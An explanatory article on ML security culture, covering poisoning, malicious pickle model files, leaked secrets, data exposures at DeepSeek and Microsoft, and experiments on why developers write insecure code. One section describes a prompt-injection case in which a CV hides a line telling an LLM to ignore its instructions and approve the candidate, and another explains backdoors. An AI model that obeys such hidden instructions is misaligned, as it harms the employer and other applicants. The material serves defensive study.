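# Security culture and collaboration between machine-learning developers and security specialists

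## What do ML developers and security specialists each bring to a system?

Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the examples. The finished set of weights is a model. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting what comes next, are the best-known kind, but companies also use models to flag fraud, read medical scans and rank job applicants.

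ML developers build, train, evaluate and deploy models. Their job titles include data scientist, research scientist and ML engineer, and most trained in statistics and modelling. Security specialists' main job is to protect systems from deliberate attack, and most of them know little about models. Both need to find vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner does not want. Much official advice assumes that vulnerabilities arise in the gap between the two professions and that a better security culture would help close it.

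### The life of an ML system

Suppose a company wants a model that scores CVs for its recruiters. *Appendix A* of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists roles that give a fair idea of who would do what.

The work begins with data collection. Data engineers and data scientists gather and clean old applications, with advice from recruiters and lawyers, and document what the dataset contains. Attackers can already do harm at this point. The NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency, warned in guidance written with partner agencies at home and abroad that anyone who can manipulate a model's data can manipulate its decision logic, because the model learns that logic from the data. One method, which security specialists call split-view poisoning, requires no break-in. Some large image datasets are in effect lists of web addresses, and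 the pictures stay on other people's sites. When the domain names of some of those sites expire, an attacker can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. Enough domains to do damage often cost about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60. A cheap remedy is for the curator to publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file) for each picture, so that downloaders can discard any file whose fingerprint has changed.

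ML developers do most of the work in the next stage, training. They choose an algorithm, run it on rented or company-owned machines, and often start from a model published by strangers, which they adjust to their own data (fine-tuning). An attacker may target the machines, the passwords and keys that open them, the software libraries, or the published model, whose file can carry malicious code. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises inspecting imported models in a separate secure zone before running them on the organisation's own network.

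In evaluation, testers run the model on examples that it did not see in training and score the answers. NIST considers it best practice for people who did not build the model to verify it. An attacker who can alter the test examples or the scoring code can make a sabotaged model appear to work properly, so RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from a US research organisation, lists evaluation among the processes to protect. Evaluation can also miss security problems, because a model's results on ten thousand honest CVs don't show how it handles a dishonest one. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to test every system for security before release, and recommends using independent security testers with skills relevant to AI.

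For deployment, software developers and system integrators connect the model to a website, to the applicant database and perhaps to the company's email, and an attacker can try to exploit each connection. The weights are also worth stealing, because they are the product of expensive computing, data and research and can be copied. Even an attacker who can only send the model questions can sometimes collect enough answers to infer private facts about the training data or to learn the model's behavior well enough to imitate it. This is one reason ETSI wants developers to limit how outsiders use the interface, for instance by capping the rate of requests.

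After that, operators monitor the running system. They log inputs and outputs, and may retrain the model on new data and user feedback, which gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. Models are harder to monitor than ordinary software. If the CV scores start to shift, applicants may have changed the way they write, or somebody may be probing the system. An ML developer will probably think of the innocent explanation and a security specialist of the hostile one. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop, points out that detecting some attacks takes real ML expertise, which many security teams may not have.

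For design, development, deployment and operation, NIST lists data scientists, system funders, human-factors experts and members of affected communities, but no security specialists. Security is one of several items under impact assessment. The lists only give examples, so it would be wrong to read much into the omission, but a manager who used them to staff a project would leave out security specialists.

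### Software flaws and model weaknesses

Some vulnerabilities in an ML system are ordinary software flaws in the code and infrastructure around the model. SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, exploits one such flaw. Suppose a website lets recruiters look up applicants by surname, and it pastes whatever they type into a database command written in a language called SQL. If an attacker types part of a command instead of a surname, the database runs it, and the attacker may be able to read or change every record. The well-known fix is to use parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname to the database separately so that it can never run the surname as a command.

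Other vulnerabilities are weaknesses of the model itself. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruitment system sends an LLM an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. The applicant has hidden a line of text in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may do so.

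Many security professionals with a background in web applications mistake this attack for SQL injection, according to David C, but LLMs have no equivalent of a parameterised query. The model receives the instruction and the CV as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack, for example by marking the CV as data. To limit the damage, David C recommends giving a model that reads something from an outside party no more privileges than that party has. A model that reads applicants' CVs would then have no access to the company's email, because no applicant has it.

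Prompt injection falls under adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models (misleading inputs, poisoned training data, the extraction of private data) and defences against them. Musser and colleagues explain why these weaknesses are hard to handle through the usual process, in which a vendor learns of a flaw and issues a patch. A patch may require expensive retraining, and the retrained model may do worse on honest inputs. Weaknesses can also appear and disappear as a company updates its model with new data. People may even disagree about whether something is a vulnerability. For example, someone whose sunglasses confuse a face-recognition system may be an attacker or may simply be wearing them because it is sunny.

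The distinction between software flaws and model weaknesses is useful but imprecise. Hidden text in a CV can do a lot of harm if the model reading it can send email, but it can at worst distort a score if the surrounding software only lets the model return a number. Poisoned pictures get into a model's training data because nobody checked a file. Reviewing only the model or only the software will miss attacks that depend on both.

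### Two ways of judging a system

An ML developer asks whether a system works on typical data. A model that scores 99 out of 100 CVs correctly is excellent for most purposes. A security specialist asks about the one it gets wrong, and about what someone could force the system to do. Attackers choose their inputs, so once they find one that fails, they can send it every time, and the model's 99% accuracy doesn't protect against them. Mathematically, the developer tries to minimise the average error over the inputs people normally send, while the specialist worries about the largest error over all the inputs an attacker could produce.

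Averaging has worked well in ML. Much of the field's progress came through benchmarks, which are shared datasets on which researchers compare their models. Researchers came to measure security the same way, as the share of tampered inputs that a model still gets right. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), an early case for bringing classical security principles to ML, argued that such a score assumes the attacker's abilities are fixed in advance, whereas real attackers study the defence and adapt.

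Security specialists have no comparable number to improve. They rely on threat modelling, a structured discussion of who might attack a system, what they could target and how, and what to do about it. Because perfect security is usually out of reach, they aim to make an attack more trouble than it is worth. Success means that nothing happens, which is harder to demonstrate than a better benchmark score. Musser and colleagues argue that the incentives in universities, industry and government all favour small gains on summary measures of performance.

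Daily habits differ too, though plenty of people fit neither type. ML work is experimental, and a developer may try dozens of variants in a week, most of which fail. The code only has to last until the result is in, and securing a failed experiment looks like wasted effort. Security specialists get used to distrusting inputs, restricting access and keeping records, and the resulting delays mostly affect other people.

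Part of the difference comes from ML's origins in open academic research. A benchmark is useful only if everyone can download it, and researchers gain standing by publishing papers, code and sometimes whole models. Commercial ML still depends on this openness. RAND lists open-source knowledge and data among the inputs to an AI system, and open-source publishing among the ways to release one. Openness helps security in some ways, because outsiders can inspect what is published and find faults, but it also makes running a stranger's files feel normal. ETSI does not aim its standard at academics who build systems purely for research and will never deploy them. That seems reasonable, but code and datasets can move from a laboratory into a product without anyone deciding that different rules now apply.

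### What security culture means

Security culture is the set of shared habits, beliefs and incentives that decide how people in an organisation treat security when nobody is checking. Official definitions are similar. *Cyber security culture principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a collective understanding of what is "normal and valued in the workplace" regarding security. *Security Culture*, from the British protective security agency CPNI, defines it as shared values about how to think about and approach security. UK Government Security adds that people's behaviour results from how far the organisation has designed security to work for them, and from the wider culture around it. An organisation that sees culture as a set of values will try persuasion, but if culture results from how the work is set up, posters and speeches will do little and the organisation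 will have to change the work.

A written policy sets out what people should do. A technical control, such as a login system that requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, works regardless of what people believe. Culture shapes what people do where policies and controls don't apply. It also affects both of them, because people often look for ways around a control that hinders them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, similarly says that technical measures have to fit in with the rest of the business, or employees face impossible choices.

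Safety culture is related to security culture and has a longer history in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety and security culture* distinguishes safety, which aims to prevent accidents, from security, which aims to prevent deliberate harm and theft. The two overlap, and a step that helps one can affect the other. AI companies tend to use "safety" more broadly, for harm from accidents, misuse and a model's own behaviour, so their safety culture covers some attacks as well. A company can care a great deal about safety in that sense and still neglect basic security, such as protecting its passwords.

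The breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, did not involve ML, but it shows that a sound security instruction can fail when staff lack the habits to carry it out. On 7 March 2017 a critical vulnerability in Apache Struts, a software package that Equifax used, became public, and the Department of Homeland Security alerted the company the next day. On 9 March, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), the company's threat team emailed more than 400 people and told anyone with Struts on their system to install the patch within 48 hours. The team held a meeting about it a week later. Equifax still did not fully patch its systems, and one of the largest data breaches in American history followed. The instruction was correct, prompt and specific, but it depended on each recipient treating it as their own job. Culture is probably not the whole explanation,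 since the committee also concluded that Equifax had no adequate security programme.

### The case for bringing the professions together

Official advice on ML security leans heavily on collaboration. The NSA urges a collaborative culture among data science, infrastructure and cybersecurity teams. ETSI requires organisations to train developers in secure coding and design for AI. Musser and colleagues want security built into every stage of development, and closer work between people who study attacks on models and people who defend computer systems. Underneath this advice is a chain of claims:

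1. ML developers without security training create vulnerabilities.
2. Security specialists could catch many of them.
3. The two groups seldom meet, so the vulnerabilities survive into use.
4. Training, shared knowledge, joint reviews and safer tools bring the groups or their knowledge together, and fewer vulnerabilities result.

This chain of claims is plausible, and the people who endorse it know the field. But a workshop's consensus and a standard's requirements are evidence of what experts believe, which is weaker than evidence that the practices work. Each claim could also fail separately. Developers may know what they ought to do but lack the time or the reason to do it, in which case a course will change little. Specialists may misjudge a model, as many apparently do with prompt injection, or may find a weakness that nobody can fully repair. The two groups may meet often, but only when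 the design is too far along to change. A safer tool might also remove a whole class of flaws without developers and specialists ever talking, which would improve security but count against the theory that collaboration is what matters.

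## What goes wrong when ML systems are built without security knowledge?

Most documented security failures in ML systems began with a choice that made sense at the time, such as downloading a model instead of training one, reusing working code, or sharing a large file by the quickest route. Security companies found most of the public cases, often before any known attacker did. They could see the mistake from outside, but not who had made it or what training that person had. The cases therefore show how a lack of security knowledge can lead to a breach, but not how often it was the cause.

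### Opening a stranger's model file

In Python, the main language of ML, a running program holds a model in memory as a set of linked objects. To share the model, a developer saves those objects to a file, and the recipient's program turns the file back into objects, a step called deserialisation. Python's built-in tool for both steps, pickle, can save almost any object. PyTorch, the leading ML library, uses pickle, which became the usual way to exchange models.

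One might expect a model file to be a long table of numbers. A pickle file is really a small program, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025):

1. The file contains a sequence of simple instructions. Python works through them in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where each instruction can add items or take them off the top.
2. Most instructions put plain data on the stack, such as a number or a piece of text.
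3. Plain data isn't enough to rebuild every object. A block of weights, for example, may need a function that reads its numbers from another file. So one instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the stack.
4. At the end, Python returns whatever is on top of the stack, which should be the model.

An attacker exploits the third step. Whoever makes the file chooses the function, and pickle doesn't limit the choice to functions related to models. Python includes one that passes commands to the operating system. A malicious file makes pickle call that function with the attacker's command, which runs while the file is still loading, before the developer has a model to inspect. Pickle is working as designed, since it normally calls functions when loading a file. If the file also rebuilds a real model, the developer may notice nothing.

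Researchers have publicised the danger of pickle files since 2011, but in March 2025 Kellas and colleagues still found them in 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Newer uploads seem to use pickle less, perhaps because of safer formats and changed defaults. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The drop is probably less steep than it looks, since the earlier figure also covers old repositories.

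The attacker's command runs with the same rights as the developer who loaded the file. An ML developer's machine often holds keys to the cloud account where the company stores its training data and rents its processors. Many programs read these keys from environment variables, settings that a malicious program can read as easily as a legitimate one. Wiping the machine doesn't disable a copied key, which usually works from anywhere until it expires or someone cancels it. The attacker can use the key to do whatever the developer was allowed to do, which may include copying the training data, replacing a finished model or renting processors at the company's expense.

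*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a malicious model file on Hugging Face. When Ali loaded it in a controlled setting, it ran commands that identified the user and the machine, collected the environment variables and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another file, from March 2026, that posed as a language model and gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. The file was only 10 kilobytes, while a real model of the advertised size would have needed about 300 megabytes. It stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

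In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the security company HiddenLayer reported its discovery of a fake OpenAI model that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. The attackers had copied the documentation of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The attack relied on this script rather than on pickle. The script displayed fake training output while, on Windows machines, it downloaded malware that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, server keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

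The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the figure almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, so the number of real victims is unknown. ML developers choose popular models from famous companies and follow their instructions every week. Someone whose only security lesson was to avoid pickle files could easily have run the script.

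### Copying code from a respected project

An inference server is a program that keeps a trained model in memory and answers requests to it. Large models don't fit on one processor, so the server splits the work among several processes, which have to exchange messages quickly. The developers of several well-known servers used a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a convenience function that receives an object from another process and unpickles whatever arrives. The function's name doesn't mention pickle, and the documentation rarely warns that this is dangerous.

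The servers accepted messages without checking who sent them, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the machine. This would be tolerable on a closed network where only the server's own processes can send messages.

Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Meta fixed it that October by switching to a format that holds only data. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and in November 2025 it published the pattern under the name ShadowMQ. SGLang's developers had noted at the top of the vulnerable file that they adapted it from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both. Oligo attributes the entire pattern to code reuse, but it traces the code's origin only for SGLang and Modular. The developers at Meta and NVIDIA may have picked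 the same convenient function independently.

Copying code is riskier than importing it as a library because a copy has no link to the original. A project that imports a library gets fixes with the next update, and automated tools can warn that the installed version is out of date. Later fixes to the original don't reach a pasted file, and the next person to borrow the code may copy the flaw again. The vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular teams dealt with the flaw in their versions in May and June 2025. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete, and Microsoft had not fixed Sarathi-Serve, a research framework with the same flaw.

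Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft all employ many security specialists, yet the flaw still got into their ML code. This gives some support to the idea that ML developers and security specialists don't work together often enough. It is less clear how much harm resulted. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, but an open connection does not always lead to a vulnerable server, and Oligo's only evidence of successful attacks is its own demonstrations. The severity of the original Meta flaw is also disputed, with The Hacker News (2025) reporting scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

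### Leaving a database or a storage link open

A company that runs a chatbot needs detailed logs that its engineers can search easily. A database that accepts connections from anywhere without a password is convenient while the service is new and changing daily. The company may also assume that nobody will find an address it has never published. A security specialist would know that strangers constantly scan the internet for open services.

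In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models had just become famous. Wiz listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public addresses, looked for services other than ordinary web pages, and within minutes found a database with no password. It held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. Anyone who found the database could also run commands on it. Wiz only listed the database's tables before telling DeepSeek, which promptly closed off access.

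The mistake that exposed DeepSeek's database was not specific to ML, and an online shop could have made it too. A basic check of which services were reachable from outside would have caught it. Wiz argues that the immediate dangers to AI applications come from this kind of infrastructure rather than from exotic attacks on models. Wiz sells infrastructure security, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the DeepSeek case is good evidence for it.

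An older case at Microsoft is more instructive because both companies involved published accounts of it. In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers put a download link for some image-recognition models in a public GitHub repository. Microsoft's storage service lets users create links to a single file, a folder or a whole storage account, with read-only access or full control, for any length of time. This link gave full control of the whole account. It expired in October 2021, and the next day someone extended it to 2051.

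The account also contained 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* (2023) notes that an attacker could also have overwritten the published models. The models were pickle files, so everyone who trusted Microsoft's repository would have run the attacker's code. Wiz reported the link to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) said the exposure put no customer data at risk.

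The researchers should have shared less, but the mistake was hard for anyone else to spot. The storage account looked private in its settings, and administrators had no list of the links because this kind of link is generated on a user's own computer. Wiz blamed the design and advised against using such links for outside sharing. Microsoft maintained that the feature had no vulnerability and that users must handle links carefully, but promised to make the feature safer.

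Microsoft's security specialists could also have caught the mistake. The company routinely scans its public repositories for such links, and the scanner found this one but wrongly marked it as a false alarm. A course for the researchers might have prevented the exposure, as might a link that opened only a single file by default or a scanner that classified the finding correctly.

### Leaving keys in notebooks and public repositories

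Many ML developers work in notebooks, documents that mix code, explanatory text and the code's output. This suits experiments because charts and tables stay next to the code that produced them, but the notebook also stores output that the developer only meant to glance at.

Suppose a developer follows the standard advice and keeps the key for an AI service in an environment variable instead of in the code. While debugging a notebook, the developer prints the settings to check that they loaded properly, and the key is saved in the notebook's output. If the developer later uploads the notebook to GitHub, anyone who can view it can use the key. Deleting the key in a later version isn't enough, because GitHub keeps the earlier versions. The safe response is to cancel the key and issue a new one.

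For *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* (2025), Wiz scanned thousands of public repositories and found hundreds of working secrets (passwords, keys and access tokens). More of them were in notebooks than in any other type of file. Wiz didn't choose the repositories systematically, so the result is only a rough guide. Of the secrets that could affect a company, 56% were in employees' personal repositories, which the company's own scanners may never cover.

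A second Wiz search, the *Exposure Report* of November 2025, covered the private companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms. Of those on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. One leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies failed to reach anyone or got no reply.

The largest count of leaked secrets comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting them. It found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. Over the year, code changes made with Anthropic's AI coding assistant, Claude Code, leaked secrets about twice as often as the average, although by December the rate had fallen to the human level.

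GitGuardian also retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. The company automatically emails people whose code contains a new leak, so many of the owners probably received a warning. If so, a lack of time to replace the secrets, or fear of breaking whatever depended on them, may explain the inaction better than a lack of knowledge does.

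### Giving production code a researcher's access

Researchers need broad access to data and machines. They may switch datasets several times a week, and asking for permission each time would greatly slow their work. So a team gives its research account the right to read every dataset, write to shared storage and start new machines. When an experiment succeeds, the company wants it in a product quickly, and the easiest way to keep the code working is to run it under the same account with the same permissions.

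When research code is deployed as a service that answers requests from strangers, its permissions matter far more. A service that scores CVs might only need to read one model and write one score. If it still has the research account's permissions, an attacker who exploits a flaw in it may be able to reach everything the researchers could.

Public reports of breaches rarely go far enough back to show where excessive permissions came from, so this chain is harder to document than the others. The closest case is a 2024 test of Hugging Face, which stores and runs models for its users. Researchers at Wiz uploaded a pickle model that gave them control of the machine running it. They then got a key from the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies credentials to programs on the machine. With that key and some common configuration errors, they could reach other customers' models. Hugging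 Face strengthened its platform afterwards. The case shows how much damage one malicious model can do when the surrounding system grants excessive permissions, but there is no sign that these permissions dated from a research phase.

Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve framework has an unfixed flaw, and because the code is public, a start-up that builds a product on it gets the flaw as well. Leaving the flaw in research code would be defensible if only researchers ran it, on isolated machines.

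### Testing a model only for accuracy

The last mistake is the only one that requires an attack on the model itself. A team releases a model because it scores well on ordinary examples, although that score barely predicts how the model will handle hostile ones.

A very simple image classifier shows why changes chosen by an attacker can have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. The classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 1 or −1, and nobody can see a change in brightness of 0.01. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a weight of 1 and darken every pixel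 with a weight of −1. The changes then all move the total in the same direction, by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

If the classifier scores ordinary pictures around 50 or −50, it will handle noise easily but fail on almost every picture an attacker adjusts. It could classify every ordinary picture correctly, and even a test with noisy pictures would make it look robust. Real models are more complicated, but small coordinated changes can defeat them too.

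Accuracy also doesn't reveal a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, often by poisoning the training data. For example, the model might behave normally unless a certain small mark appears in a picture. The test pictures don't contain the mark, so the backdoored model can get the same score as a clean one. Anyone who had used Microsoft's storage link to replace a model with a backdoored version could have matched the original's published accuracy.

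Testing an ML system's resistance to attack has to start with threat modelling, which an ML developer can do but may not think of without a security specialist's help.

### Counting flaws in ML software

Counts of flaws in ML software vary widely depending on what researchers count. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found references to 897 different CVEs (catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities) in discussions on the GitHub pages of 94 ML projects. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) searched the CVE catalogue for flaws in two leading ML libraries that suited a particular kind of attack, and found eight, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. The first figure counts mentions, so a project that diligently tracks flaws in other people's software can raise it, while the second leaves out every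 flaw that didn't suit the attack.

Security vendors publish much larger numbers. Protect AI scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, while another vendor, JFrog, found more than 100 models that could run code, according to The Next Web (2026). A suspicious model is often harmless. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless models, and it wrongly flagged 177 of them (25.1%). All 21 recent files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe were among these harmless models. Attackers make the models that really are malicious, so those models are evidence of attackers' interest in ML rather than of poor work by ML developers.

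GitGuardian's totals have different problems. Public code grew by about 43% in 2025, faster than the number of leaked secrets, and secrets per repository have stayed roughly stable for years. The company also added 105 detectors that year, many of them for AI services, so part of the 81% rise may come from better detection. It found 113,000 keys for DeepSeek alone, a service that few people had used a year earlier. A leaked key for an AI service doesn't show that an ML developer leaked it, because millions of ordinary programmers now use these services without training a model.

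Wiz's first search found secrets in around 20% of the organisations it checked, and its second found them in 65% of the leading AI companies. These figures cannot be compared directly, because the second search went much deeper, into deleted copies of repositories and the personal accounts of staff, and Wiz did not run the same search on any companies outside AI.

The problems developers report can look more mundane. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found that the most frequent security issue in AI projects was incompatibility between software dependencies, and that unsafe use of pickle was also common. Incompatibility can leave a developer who knows about a flaw unable to install the fix without breaking the model.

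None of these counts shows whether ML developers are worse at security than other programmers. That would require searching code from comparable teams of both kinds with the same tools and counting confirmed flaws per developer or per thousand lines.

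## Does a lack of security training make developers write vulnerable code?

The incidents above show what developers did, but rarely why they did it. Experiments can help explain why, because researchers can give programmers a task, change one condition and inspect the code. The participants in the best-known experiments were students and ordinary software developers, so the results apply to ML developers only by analogy.

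Developers may write vulnerable code because they don't know enough about security, because nobody asked them to make the code secure, because their tools are hard to use safely, or because they don't have enough time. Several of these are often true at once, but they call for different remedies. Training may teach developers what they don't know, but it won't make a confusing library easier to use or give them more time.

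### What trained developers still get wrong

For *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) spent six months examining 94 programs from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a secure-programming contest. Teams had just under two weeks to build a program, and scored points if it worked and ran fast. They then got each other's source code and earned more points for successful attacks, while the teams they attacked lost points. Finally, teams could fix the flaws others had found.

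In one of the tasks, teams wrote a program that adds records to a log. An attacker could read and alter the log file but did not have the key. A good solution needed encryption, to keep the records private, and a message authentication code, which works like a seal and shows whether anyone has changed the file. Votipka and colleagues found 182 different vulnerabilities across the contest's three tasks and sorted them into three classes:

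- **Security not attempted (50% of projects).** The team left out a necessary protection. Nearly all the teams that needed encryption used it, but 23 of the 79 that needed an authentication code had none.
- **Security misunderstood (56%).** The team tried to protect the data but got the idea wrong. For example, one team sealed each log entry separately, so an attacker could still delete entries or change their order. Others used a fixed value where the encryption needed an unpredictable one.
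- **Careless slip (21%).** The team had the right idea but made a programming error. One program checked each incoming message against a list of earlier messages, to catch an attacker who resent an old one, but it never added anything to the list.

Many projects had more than one kind of flaw. In 78% of projects, developers left out a protection or misunderstood one, which seems to strongly support the view that developers need more training.

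But most of these people had just been trained. About three-quarters of the teams entered the contest at the end of a series of online courses that included software security and cryptography. The series took 24 weeks, according to *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020), in the magazine *;login:*. The lecture slides covered every protection that the contest required, yet 55% of the teams from the course left out at least one of the less obvious ones. Votipka and colleagues found no significant difference between these teams and the rest, and no significant effect of programming experience.

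They conclude that training and experience probably have a small effect at most. This seems too strong, at least for training. The other teams had also chosen to enter a secure-programming contest, so many of them probably knew a fair amount about security. A comparison with developers who had no such interest might have given a different result. The result does show that people can hear a lecture on authentication codes and soon afterwards fail to notice that their own program needs one.

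The three classes also involve some guesswork, because the researchers worked from the code without interviewing the teams. The contest rewarded speed, and security checks take time to run. One team switched off its database library's automatic check for tampering and noted that this improved performance. Votipka and colleagues counted this as a misunderstanding, but the team may have known the risk and accepted it.

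### What happens when nobody asks for security

Password storage is a convenient test because experts agree on the right method. A website should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, and compare hashes when the user logs in. Nobody can directly work out a password from its hash. Before hashing, the program should add random text (a salt) to each password, and the hash function should be deliberately slow. A thief who steals the database then has to guess every password separately, and each guess takes time.

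In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 20 computer science students in Bonn eight hours to build the registration page of a social network. The team extended the experiment to 40 students in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018). They told half of the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy programming interfaces are to use. They assigned students to the groups at random, after balancing them for skill.

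Twelve of the 20 students with the instruction at least hashed the passwords, compared with none of the 20 without it. Of the students without the instruction, eight did not know that hashing and salting mattered, two wrongly believed their code was secure, and two had tried to secure it but failed. The other eight knew that security was needed or had left it out on purpose, for example because it was not part of the task or because they cared more about getting the program to work. These are the students' own accounts, and some may have preferred to look careless rather than ignorant.

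The instruction probably helped with students' lack of knowledge as well as their motivation. Every student who produced a secure solution used copied code. Someone who has never heard of salting can learn about it in an afternoon, but first needs to know to look for a secure method.

Of the 28 students whose solutions were not secure, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers. Only 4 of the 22 who were not told to store passwords securely hashed them in their first version, compared with 13 of the 21 who were told. If a freelancer delivered plain-text passwords, the researchers asked, "Could you also store it securely?" Of the 18 freelancers who got this request, 12 then added a hash. Half of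 the 18 needed about three hours or less.

Some freelancers wrote insecure code even when asked for security. Eight ended up using Base64, which only rewrites text in different characters and which anyone can reverse without a key. One of them called the result "very tough to decrypt". Others used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt. The researchers counted any hash as secure, so these totals overstate how much of the code was secure.

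*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the whole series of experiments, adds 36 developers employed by companies. These developers produced significantly more secure solutions than the students, but the instruction made a significant difference to them too.

Because the researchers assigned the instruction at random, these experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the contest. They suggest that many developers leave out security because nobody mentioned it. Still, telling developers to store passwords securely also tells them that passwords need protection. If the danger is less familiar, someone has to know about it before they can ask developers to guard against it.

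The password experiments provide much less evidence about training. The 40 students had taken between zero and four security courses, and this had no significant effect on the security of their code. But the confidence interval ran from a 71% reduction in the odds of a secure solution to a sevenfold increase. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a large benefit.

The evidence that programming experience helps is somewhat better. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, hired through a freelancing site, to write a small web application with user accounts. They told everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the code for five kinds of flaw. More experienced programmers wrote significantly more secure code, while help from an AI assistant made no significant difference. Naiakshina's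 team found no effect of experience among students, but 70% of those students had used the language for two years or less, so there was little experience to compare. Experienced programmers may also differ from beginners in other ways, and years of programming are not the same as security training.

### How tools, sources and deadlines affect the code

Developers look up much of what they need, and where they look affects how secure their code is. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*, involving 54 people with some experience of writing Android apps. Most were students. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four small tasks, such as storing a user's login details on the phone. The instructions did not mention security.

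The researchers divided the participants into four groups of nearly equal size. The first could use only Android's official documentation, the second only Stack Overflow (a site where programmers answer each other's questions), and the third only two books. The fourth could use anything. The researchers had checked in advance that each source contained a secure answer to every task.

| Permitted source | Solutions that worked | Secure solutions among them |
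|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Two books | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) |

People who used Stack Overflow were much more likely to write insecure code than people who used the official documentation, but each group produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, while the documentation group produced 3 and more often failed to finish. A manager who checks only whether a program works would therefore prefer the Stack Overflow group to the documentation group. People who used books produced the most solutions that were both working and secure, 27.

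The groups probably started with about the same knowledge, so it is hard to explain the gap by ignorance alone. The 14 participants who worked or had recently worked as programmers completed more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

Insecure snippets also reach real products. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack overflow considered harmful?*, examined 1.3 million Android apps and found code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Of the apps with Stack Overflow code, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet. Copying can also produce secure code, as it did when the Bonn students copied code for password storage. The result depends on what the developer finds and whether the developer is looking for something secure.

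The choice of tool can also matter. Half of the Bonn students used Spring, a framework with built-in support for secure password storage, and the other half had to write that part themselves. Among students with the security instruction, 7 of 10 Spring users and 5 of 10 others hashed the passwords. The seven Spring users who did so all scored 6 out of 7 for the quality of their method, while the other five students scored between 2 and 6. The student sample was too small for these differences to be significant, but Naiakshina's thesis reports a significant effect of the framework for both students and company developers.

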